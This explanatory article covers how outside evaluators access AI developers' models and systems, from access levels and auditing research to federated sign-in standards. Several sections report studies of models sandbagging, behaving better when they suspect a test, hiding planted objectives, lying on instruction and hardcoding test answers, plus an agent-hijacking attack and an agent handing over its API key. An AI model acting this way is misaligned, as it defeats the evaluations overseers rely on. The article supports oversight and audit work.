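# How third-party AI auditors get access to developers' evaluation systems

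## What does an outside evaluator need to reach, and what does signing in involve?

In third-party AI evaluation, an organisation independent of an AI developer, called the evaluator, tests the developer's models or checks its safety practices. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, and run the systems on which people test them. An evaluator acts as an auditor when it checks a developer's claims against the evidence, or its conduct against a standard or a law. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a serious audit has to rest on information that the public cannot see.

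Anyone with an account can test a model that is already on sale. Before release, the model exists only on the developer's computers, as do the training records, test code and logs. Together with the connections that lead to them, these make up the developer's evaluation infrastructure. To examine it, an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission and a way to prove their identity to the developer's systems.

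### Who does the testing

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates in KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Evaluators tend to specialise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) for tests of whether a model could automate AI research, replicate itself or commit sabotage. It lists Apollo Research for covert and deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio for biological risks. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, another non-profit, says it will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI reviewing the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

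Commercial firms do similar work. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will test models and their safeguards at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Goodfire instead sells expertise in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model while it computes.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test under voluntary agreements and bring national security expertise that private evaluators may lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that could let an attacker take control of a session, and its demonstration attack worked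 about half the time. The attack exploited ordinary software flaws and also tricked the AI agent, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed it.

For years, most outside testing consisted of sending prompts through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots. Some evaluators also got copies of unreleased models, at OpenAI from GPT-4 onwards. In the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

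### What the work has to reach

The access an outside evaluator needs depends on what they are trying to find out, and some of the work needs no access to a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, describes what different assessments require in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). To replicate a developer's test, an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. To review a method, the outsider mostly needs documents: the test specification, the reasons for it and the statistics.

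OpenAI chose a review of that kind for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. To estimate the worst a malicious user could do with the model, the company had retrained it to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside experts instead spent several weeks reading the methods and results, and the company changed its procedure on their advice.

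Evaluators who bring their own tests need a working model, and they often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to answer any request, including harmful ones. They ask for this version because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens might still know a great deal about them.

| Resource | What it is | Work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | A network address to which a program sends prompts and from which it gets outputs | Benchmarks, simulated attacks |
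| Variant with fewer safeguards | The model without its training to refuse, or without the filters around it | Measuring abilities that a refusal would hide |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the model from different points in training | Finding out when a behaviour appeared |
| Activations and weights | The numbers a model computes as it handles a prompt, and the fixed numbers that training produced | Interpretability |
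| Training data and records | What the model learned from, and how the developer intervened | Checking whether training rewarded a bad habit |
| Logs | Records of what models and systems did | Looking for misconduct in real use |
| Source code | The programs that train, test and monitor models | Running experiments with the developer's own tools |
| Staff | Interviews, meetings, messages | Learning how decisions happen, and what the documents leave out |

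Brundage and colleagues give a much longer list that includes board minutes, organisation charts, approval emails and casual conversations with employees. An auditor of a whole company may care more about these than about the model.

Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI shows that the access an evaluator needs depends on the question it has to answer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will assess, all about subversion, meaning covert work by a model against its developers' intentions: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can start on the claim about strong tests with only an endpoint. The claims about training and internal use require material that Apollo cannot get by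 prompting a model. For the first, it has to see training data and records of the developer's interventions, and for the second, it needs the behaviours that OpenAI's monitoring systems have flagged.

METR goes further and asks for access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, much like what an employee studying the same questions would have, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. In November 2026 OpenAI offered its assessors "some of" the resources its own researchers use. The resources listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* include most of the items in the table above, among them source code and discussions with staff. However, each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree the task requires.

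Talking with a developer's employees helps an evaluator, though it is easy to undervalue compared with access to weights and code. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees show outsiders what they are missing. She also wants evaluators to be able to read the company's internal messages. She seems right, because an evaluator can request only the records it knows about.

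An evaluator using a plain endpoint still needs enough queries and a model that stays the same throughout the test. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators run into very low query limits, and that some providers, without notice, update a model in the middle of a test or swap in a compressed version when demand is high. Results from before and after such a change should not be averaged together. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions confidential. If a developer keeps the questions and trains on them, its next model will have seen them before being tested. OpenAI reports that it has agreed to retain no data where an evaluation called for it, but according to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise that they will not train on evaluation data.

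### Four levels of access

Brundage and colleagues sort these resources into four access levels.

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a system and study the outputs. An evaluator can use it to test, for example, whether a model will help a persistent user break into a particular kind of server. A successful attempt is solid evidence that it will, but failed attempts are weaker evidence that it won't, because a prompt nobody tried might have worked.

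Grey-box access adds a partial view of what happens between input and output. The evaluator might read the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces before its answer, or see the probability the model gave each possible next word. A typical question for this access is whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). OpenAI acknowledges that some sandbagging might be visible only in the chain of thought.

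White-box access gives an evaluator the model's full activations, weights and architecture. An interpretability researcher could then look directly at whether the model internally represents a statement as false while asserting it, instead of inferring this from the wording of the answer.

Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, documentation, logs and the organisation's records. Brundage and colleagues also include helpful-only variants and custom fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own terms). This access suits questions like Apollo's about whether training rewarded the behaviour the developer was trying to prevent.

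White-box access includes everything in grey-box access, which includes everything in black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an evaluator could read all of a company's incident logs without seeing any of the model's activations.

Sources define black-, grey- and white-box access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes both reading the raw chain of thought and querying a helpful-only model as black-box access, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. Two contracts could therefore both promise "grey-box access" but provide different things. Listing each resource in the contract avoids this problem.

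Charnock and colleagues also point out that a developer can give deeper access without handing over the model. An API can return probabilities or activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The access level is then a set of permissions on an account, and the developer has to know whose account it is.

### What happens when an evaluator signs in

The sign-in methods come from general computer security. Developers' public announcements up to November 2026 describe what evaluators may see but do not appear to name the sign-in protocols in use, so this section uses an invented example.

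Tomasz works for Larkfield, a non-profit evaluator, and has to put 400 questions to a model that a developer plans to release in three weeks. His laptop sends a request over the internet to the developer's server, which has to check two things before it passes any question to the model. Authentication establishes who is asking, in this case whether the request really comes from Tomasz at Larkfield. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. For example, Tomasz might be allowed to query one checkpoint up to 5,000 times until Friday, and to see the chain of thought but no activations. If he asks for the training data, the server should refuse him even though he has proved his identity.

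The crudest solution is an API key, a long random string that works like a password for programs. The developer emails one to Larkfield, and Tomasz and five colleagues all paste it into their scripts, which makes it a shared credential. The developer cannot tell the six users apart from its logs, or tell any of them from a thief. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though that key gave access only to public models.

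The inconvenience arises because the two organisations manage identities separately. Larkfield issues its staff with accounts and laptops, knows who they are, and closes the accounts when they leave. An organisation's identity domain is the set of accounts and machines whose identities it issues and vouches for. The developer has its own domain, and Tomasz is not in it. The developer could create an account for him. Something like this probably happens with embedded evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. But the developer may not hear about it when Tomasz quits Larkfield, and his second account would then stay open. Alternatively, the developer could accept Larkfield's word for who he is, in a form that a machine can check.

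Public-key cryptography makes such checks possible. Tomasz's laptop generates two mathematically linked keys, each a number or small group of numbers. He keeps the private key secret, ideally in a chip that never releases it, and can share the public key with anyone. The laptop can use the private key to produce a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can verify that signature but can't use the key to produce a new one.

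A a small example of RSA, a widely used signing method, can be worked out on a pocket calculator. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "5", the laptop computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The server computes 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5, which matches the message. This works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20, and 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), where 3 and 11 are the prime factors of 33. Anyone who factors 33, which takes a second, can work out the private key. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor in any practical time. Real systems also sign a short fingerprint computed from the message, so that changing one comma makes the signature fail.

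When Tomasz signs in, the server sends his laptop a new random number, the laptop signs it with a secret key that never leaves the laptop, and the server checks the signature against his public key. An eavesdropper who records the exchange can't reuse it to sign in, because the next random number will be different. Copying the server's list of public keys doesn't help an attacker either, because signing requires the secret key.

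The developer has a public key that supposedly belongs to Tomasz, but an impostor could have sent it. A certificate solves this problem by binding the key to a name and an expiry date, in this case Tomasz at Larkfield and 31 March. A certificate authority (CA) that both sides trust checks his identity and signs the certificate with its own private key. The developer can then verify the certificate of anyone the CA has vouched for, using only the CA's public key, which it has to obtain carefully but only once. If Tomasz loses his laptop, the CA can revoke his certificate before it expires, but this helps only if the developer's server checks for revocations. A careless CA is a more serious risk than a lost laptop because it might certify an impostor.

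A valid certificate gives Tomasz no right to query anything. It settles authentication, and the developer still decides on authorisation.

Certificates also identify the developer to the evaluator. Before Tomasz's laptop sends 400 confidential questions, it checks the certificate of the developer's server, just as a browser does with a bank's website. This check does not establish which model produced the answers, so it would not reveal the silent substitutions that Brundage and colleagues describe.

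An evaluator's test program may run overnight, sending requests when nobody is there to sign in. Storing the evaluator's private key in the script would make the key as easy to steal as an API key. The program needs a workload identity, which is issued to running software instead of to a person.

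## How much access does an evaluation need?

Before an auditor can start work, the developer has to decide how much access to give. Evaluators usually want more than an API endpoint, and developers hesitate to provide it. Much of the debate has relied on the intuition that more access is better, but several research groups have now measured what evaluators gain by looking inside a model. They found a large gain for some questions and almost none for others.

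### The case for looking inside

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly pursued high scores instead of good answers. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed.

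One API team is a very small sample. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result alone doesn't show which of them it needed. But Sheshadri and colleagues report a similar result from a later game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify the models that were sandbagging.

Evaluators have another reason to examine a model's internals when the model can recognise tests. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with the auditing institute AVERI, calls this ability evaluation awareness and argues that evaluators should now assume it is always present.

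Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Deleting the passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Reading the chain of thought reveals a model's suspicion that it is being tested only if the model writes it down. Anthropic also examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. When it suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

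Apollo Research wants evaluators to have, at minimum, access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can dampen a model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should have the same control. More generally, they should get any access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

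Apollo earns money from evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in the answer. The o3 experiment also needed less than white-box access, since an endpoint that accepts edited reasoning would probably be enough. But the Mythos Preview result does depend on activations. Equal access for inside and outside testers seems the easiest demand to defend, because an outsider who cannot repeat a developer's test has to trust the result.

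### What developers stand to lose

Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and the privacy of personal data as reasons for developers to refuse access. They also note that even an ordinary API reveals some information. Researchers have used APIs to work out features of a model's design, extract parts of its training data and train imitation models on its answers.

Deeper access adds to the risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that activations could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one might unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to a competitor. Developers also have to find staff to supervise the access, often shortly before a release.

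Some restrictions come from outside the company. Privacy law limits who may see certain datasets, and Brundage and colleagues mention that export controls may keep some information from foreign nationals.

A developer that sells API access already runs the risk that customers will copy its model's answers, so that risk is a weak reason to refuse an evaluator the same access. Developers have a stronger reason to withhold activations, training methods and versions of the model without safeguards, because ordinary customers don't get these. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal protections can probably contain the risks of sharing them too.

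### Measuring access against queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied how much an auditor gains from each of three resources: access to the model's internals, queries to the model, and computing power. For each task, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job and varied the resources available to them.

The lowest level of access included only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The number of adjustable parameters in the probe served as a proxy for computing power.

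The researchers tried every combination 64 times with different random choices, which came to 71,680 runs for lie detection alone. When two combinations reach the same score, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and the probes estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries.

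For reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone were enough for a good estimate, so an auditor could do without the hidden layers. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. With four queries, two per group, each group's plain average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

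Bias in a language model can be harder to detect without access to its internals. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that shifts a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept, then checks whether the model's predictions change. The method often showed substantial bias where an input-output test had shown little. A different input-output test then confirmed the risk. An evaluator with only an API could therefore have found the bias, but would have had to think of the right test.

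In the next task, the developer cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. This changes the prediction, for example from refusal to approval. The researchers simulated such cheating with 1,500 small classifiers.

Each probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the prediction stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model, and extra computing power rarely helped.

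How much access an auditor needs depends partly on how hard the developer tries to deceive them. In this simulation, no number of queries could make up for missing access, but the developer cheated carefully, choosing substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the original. In a variant where the developer simply took the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the model was barely confident in its answers on those inputs, so the raw score was enough to catch the developer almost every time.

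For the last task, detecting lies, the researchers used four language models with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A user asks whether a statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets that statement right. The probe's input includes the question and the reply but not the instructions.

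The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the four models, for the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

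The averages hide differences between models. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without access to a hidden layer scored 0.88, better than the 0.85 for 100 transcripts with it, so more data could replace access. On Qwen, the 3,000 transcripts without access scored 0.88, while the 100 with it scored 0.98. A contract or law that sets minimum access by testing one model could therefore set the wrong minimum for another.

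Goyal and colleagues treat all these scores as lower bounds because they could only try some probe designs, and a better method might get more out of the same resources. Their probes read a compressed summary of each hidden layer, and the best of them scored 0.964 on Mistral with one layer. In one check, a simple logistic regression that read the whole layer scored 0.994. The scores therefore don't prove that API access is insufficient or that deeper layers are useless, even where API access scored low or deeper layers added little.

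The experiments also leave out access to weights, training data and internal documents, and the ability to choose each query based on the last answer. Their finding of diminishing returns applies only to reading activations, so it does not contradict the auditing game, where the successful team also had training data.

### When more access does not help

An evaluator needs examples of lies to train a lie detector, but the lies that matter most may be of a kind nobody has collected. Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on three kinds of lies the probes had not been trained on, including one in which a model picks a wrong answer because the user has announced a plan to build a weapon. Even with full access and all the training data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these new kinds.

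On the weapons questions, probes that used word probabilities did better than probes that also used hidden layers. With the most training data, scores fell close to chance on two models. Across all the new kinds of lie, more training data slightly lowered the average score of the probes that used hidden layers. The researchers suspect that these probes had learned details of one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

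Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 planted habits, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each version not to admit to its habit. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and then made ten guesses at what the habit was.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote many different text fragments, the audited model continued them, and the agent read the continuations.

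White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the model versions that were easiest to audit. On the versions with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

The agent sometimes failed to follow up on useful evidence. One version of the audited model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool pointed to activity related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

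These results are better evidence about the tools and the agent than about what activations contain. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the software that operates a tool on the agent's behalf matters as much as the tool itself, though perhaps less so as agents improve. The black-box tools also require more than ordinary chat access, because an evaluator has to be able to write the first words of the model's reply or send raw text without marking it as part of a conversation. A developer that wants to help evaluators without exposing activations could start by allowing this kind of access.

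### Two scales for describing access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what they know about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three levels, each including the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, filters that can be switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they work, a summary of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
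| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, control over sampling, responses of the safety filters | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A release decision that hangs on the result |

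Gradients measure how a small change inside the model would alter its output. The 20-day minimum comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators have often had less time, and those who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

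They also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be very hard to find through an API even for someone who has read all the training data. This does not necessarily contradict Goyal and colleagues, who compare different things, and both groups allow for some trade-offs. Charnock and colleagues say, for instance, that word probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because an evaluator who has them needs fewer samples for a reliable result.

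Brundage and colleagues start instead with how much the public can rely on an audit's conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to a company as well as its models, and at higher levels auditors take less of what the company says on trust.

| Level | Length | Access | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API to several versions, chain of thought, scores for possible next words, an organisation chart, written statements from the company | Deliberate concealment, systems the company did not mention | $300,000 to $600,000 |
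| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computer use, some training data, staff interviews | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
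| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The level an auditor needs depends on what they want to conclude. At AAL-1, they might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would need AAL-3 to conclude that a company has carried out no large training runs in secret.

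Deep access to one model cannot support a claim like that. An auditor could inspect every activation of a company's flagship product and still miss a riskier model that only the company's employees use. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-4 infeasible with existing technology but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

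## How can an evaluator's staff sign in without a shared password or key?

A developer's servers have to link any access that the developer grants to somebody. If Tomasz and his five colleagues at Larkfield share one API key, the developer can link their access only to Larkfield as a whole.

Suppose someone uses the shared key at 2 a.m. to ask a helpful-only model 300 questions about nerve agents. This may be part of the evaluation, but to find out, the developer has to ask Larkfield, and Larkfield has to ask the six people who have the key and rely on their answers.

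The developer also can't remove just one person's access. When Tomasz leaves, it has to replace the key, which locks out the other five until they update their scripts. A week before a release, everyone will be tempted to put that off. A copied key works from any computer until somebody cancels it.

A stolen key can go unnoticed for weeks. METR (2026) reports that in March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. A bug in the researcher's app silently turned the login off. An attacker found the app, asked one of the agents for its API key, and over three weeks used up about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. The extra traffic did not stand out because METR's evaluations often use huge amounts of computing and produce strange errors. The key also had no spending limit.

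Better sign-in for staff would not have prevented this theft by itself, because a running program held the key, and programs need their own way to authenticate. But the case shows that a developer or an evaluator can learn little from a shared key.

### Three ways to let a team in

| Arrangement | Who checks identity | Who removes a leaver | What the developer's log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Nobody; having the key is enough | Nobody can remove one person, so the developer replaces the key for all | The key |
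| Guest accounts | The developer | The developer, once somebody tells it | A person |
| Federation | The evaluator, when the person signs in | The evaluator, by closing the person's own work account | A person, and the organisation that vouched for them |

The developer can create a guest account for each outsider, so that its log shows which person signed in. But the developer then takes on part of Larkfield's personnel work. It has to confirm who Tomasz is, give him a second set of credentials, and wait for Larkfield to email when he leaves. If Larkfield works with four developers, it must send four of these emails each time someone leaves.

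One advantage of guest accounts is that an attacker who takes over Larkfield's login system can't use it to get into a guest account at the developer, as long as nobody can reset the guest password through a Larkfield email address.

Federation is an agreement, and the technical set-up to support it, for one identity domain to accept identities that another has verified. Larkfield already runs or rents an identity provider, the service that signs its staff in to their email and files. When Tomasz wants to reach the developer's systems, this service sends the developer an assertion, which is a signed, short-lived statement that he has authenticated. Tomasz doesn't need a password at the developer, and Larkfield doesn't share his Larkfield password with it.

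### A federated sign-in, step by step

*OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines one widely used way to sign in without a shared password or key. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth 2.0, an older standard that lets an app use part of someone's online account. It adds a standard way to tell the app who the person is and how they signed in, which OAuth alone lacks.

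Before anyone signs in, the two organisations exchange metadata, the technical details their servers need to recognise each other. The developer gets the addresses of Larkfield's identity provider and the public key that verifies its signatures. Larkfield gets an identifier for the developer's evaluation portal and the exact web address where it may send people after they sign in.

Larkfield can publish its current key at an agreed address, so that it can replace the key later without phone calls. *Common Federation Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), forbids wildcards in addresses, because an entry covering every address under example.com would also cover pages that some unknown user controls.

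On Monday at 9:00, Tomasz signs in.

1. He opens the developer's portal and picks Larkfield. The portal generates a random value, called a nonce, and redirects his browser to Larkfield's sign-in page, passing along the nonce and its own identifier.
2. Larkfield's identity provider authenticates him, or finds that he has already signed in that morning. OpenID Connect leaves the method to Larkfield.
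3. The identity provider redirects his browser back to the portal with a one-time code. The code contains no information about Tomasz.
4. The developer's server sends the code straight to Larkfield's server and proves its own identity as it does so.
5. Larkfield's server replies with the assertion, which OpenID Connect calls an ID token. It usually adds a token for looking up Tomasz's profile at Larkfield. That token opens nothing at the developer.
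6. The developer's server checks the assertion, finds Tomasz's account and opens a session, so that he doesn't have to authenticate again on every page.

Using a code keeps the assertion out of Tomasz's browser, where a malicious extension might copy it. NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs* (IdPs are identity providers) requires such a code to work only once and recommends that it expire within five minutes.

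In step 4, the developer's server often proves its identity with a secret that both servers hold. This is a shared credential, but no member of staff handles it and it doesn't let anyone query a model. NIST requires a separate secret for each pair of organisations. Using a key pair instead removes the need for a shared secret, because the private key stays on the developer's server.

#### What the assertion contains

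| Field | In Tomasz's assertion | What the developer's server requires |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Larkfield's identity provider | An exact match with the provider it registered |
| Subject | A code that Larkfield uses only for Tomasz | An account linked to this code and this issuer |
| Audience | The developer's evaluation portal | Its own identifier |
| Expiry | 9:05 | A time that has not passed |
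| Nonce | The random value from step 1 | The value it sent with this request |

The assertion also includes its time of issue and Larkfield's signature. NIST also calls for a serial number of some kind and the time Tomasz last authenticated.

NIST lists seven checks for the developer's server, each of which stops a different attack. The server first verifies the signature with Larkfield's public key to detect a forged or altered assertion. OpenID Connect uses RSA signatures by default. Sakimura and colleagues let a server skip this check if it fetched the assertion over a direct, encrypted connection and checked the other server's certificate, but NIST has no such exception.

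The server then checks that the assertion came from the expected issuer. The subject code identifies a user only in combination with the issuer. Two evaluators might both have a user number 1042, and a server that checked only the code would let one of those users into the other's account.

The time check limits how long a thief could use a stolen assertion. Within those few minutes, the server also has to record each assertion it accepts and reject it if it is sent again.

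The audience check is especially useful to evaluators who work for competing developers. Suppose Larkfield also tests models for a second company, and a dishonest employee of that company keeps an assertion Tomasz has just used to sign in there and presents it to the first company. The signature is genuine and the assertion has not expired, but the first company's server refuses it because its audience is the second company.

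The nonce ties the assertion to the sign-in that Tomasz started. Without it, an attacker might insert a captured assertion into their own session. OpenID Connect makes the nonce optional in this kind of sign-in, so the developer should make sure its software sends one.

Finally, the server compares the assertion with the terms the two organisations agreed. If Tomasz authenticated 30 minutes ago, that may be recent enough for him to read documentation, but the developer might ask Larkfield to authenticate him again before showing him a model's activations.

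#### How SAML differs

SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is an older standard for the same purpose, and many universities and large companies still use it. Its assertions are in XML, a format for structured text. In SAML's usual form for websites, Tomasz's browser carries the assertion from Larkfield to the developer, instead of carrying a code that the developer exchanges for it.

The developer's server therefore has no direct connection to Larkfield and must rely on the signature and the other checks. NIST advises against passing assertions through the browser when there is an alternative, because they can end up in browser histories and server logs. SAML has a variant that sends only a reference through the browser, and under either standard, Larkfield can encrypt the assertion so that only the developer can read it.

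OpenID Connect with a one-time code seems the better choice if both organisations are starting from scratch. If Larkfield's identity provider supports only SAML, a developer still has no good reason to use a shared key.

### How far to trust the other organisation

A valid signature shows that Larkfield's identity provider issued the assertion, but not that Larkfield checked Tomasz's passport or requires him to use a strong password.

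NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) deal with this through a trust agreement, which sets the terms on which one organisation accepts identities from another. The agreement states whose accounts it covers, which personal details the developer may request and why, how strong the sign-in must be, how the developer creates accounts, and how long each side keeps data. Larkfield's agreement might cover only the six people on the evaluation, let the developer ask for a name and work email, and require a hardware key for every sign-in.

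Like a certificate, a trust agreement leaves authorisation to the developer.

NIST's *Federation Assurance Level (FAL)* sorts arrangements into three levels, each including the protections of the one below.

| | FAL1 | FAL2 | FAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | The user can make it on the spot | The organisations make it beforehand | The organisations make it beforehand |
| Exchange of identifiers and keys | Automatic or manual | Automatic or manual | Manual set-up |
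| Services that may accept one assertion | Several, though one is better | One | One |
| Protection against slipped-in assertions | Recommended | Required; sign-in starts at the service | Required; sign-in starts at the service |
| What the user has to present | An assertion | An assertion | An assertion and proof that they hold a particular key |

Federation Assurance Level 1 (FAL1) covers the "sign in with" buttons on shopping sites, where the customer sets up the agreement between the two sites by clicking. That is too loose for access to an unreleased model. At FAL2, the evaluator and the developer must agree terms in advance, and the identifier for each person may not contain a name, an email address or an employee number. The evaluator can still send the person's name to the developer as a separate item if the agreement allows it.

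The extra key at FAL3 protects the developer if someone takes over Larkfield's identity provider. It also adds work, since somebody has to issue keys and replace lost ones.

NIST writes chiefly for US federal agencies, so an AI developer would be following these levels by choice. NIST allows a service to accept FAL2 for ordinary actions and require FAL3 for sensitive ones. It gives an example of a similar rule for the strength of sign-in, in which staff at a dam need a stronger method to change the flow of water than to read the gauges. For an evaluation, FAL2 seems reasonable for prompting a model with its safeguards on, while access to activations, training data or helpful-only models probably justifies FAL3.

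### Opening and closing accounts

Even with federation, the developer usually keeps a local account for Tomasz, which records his permissions and past activity. NIST describes three ways to create it.

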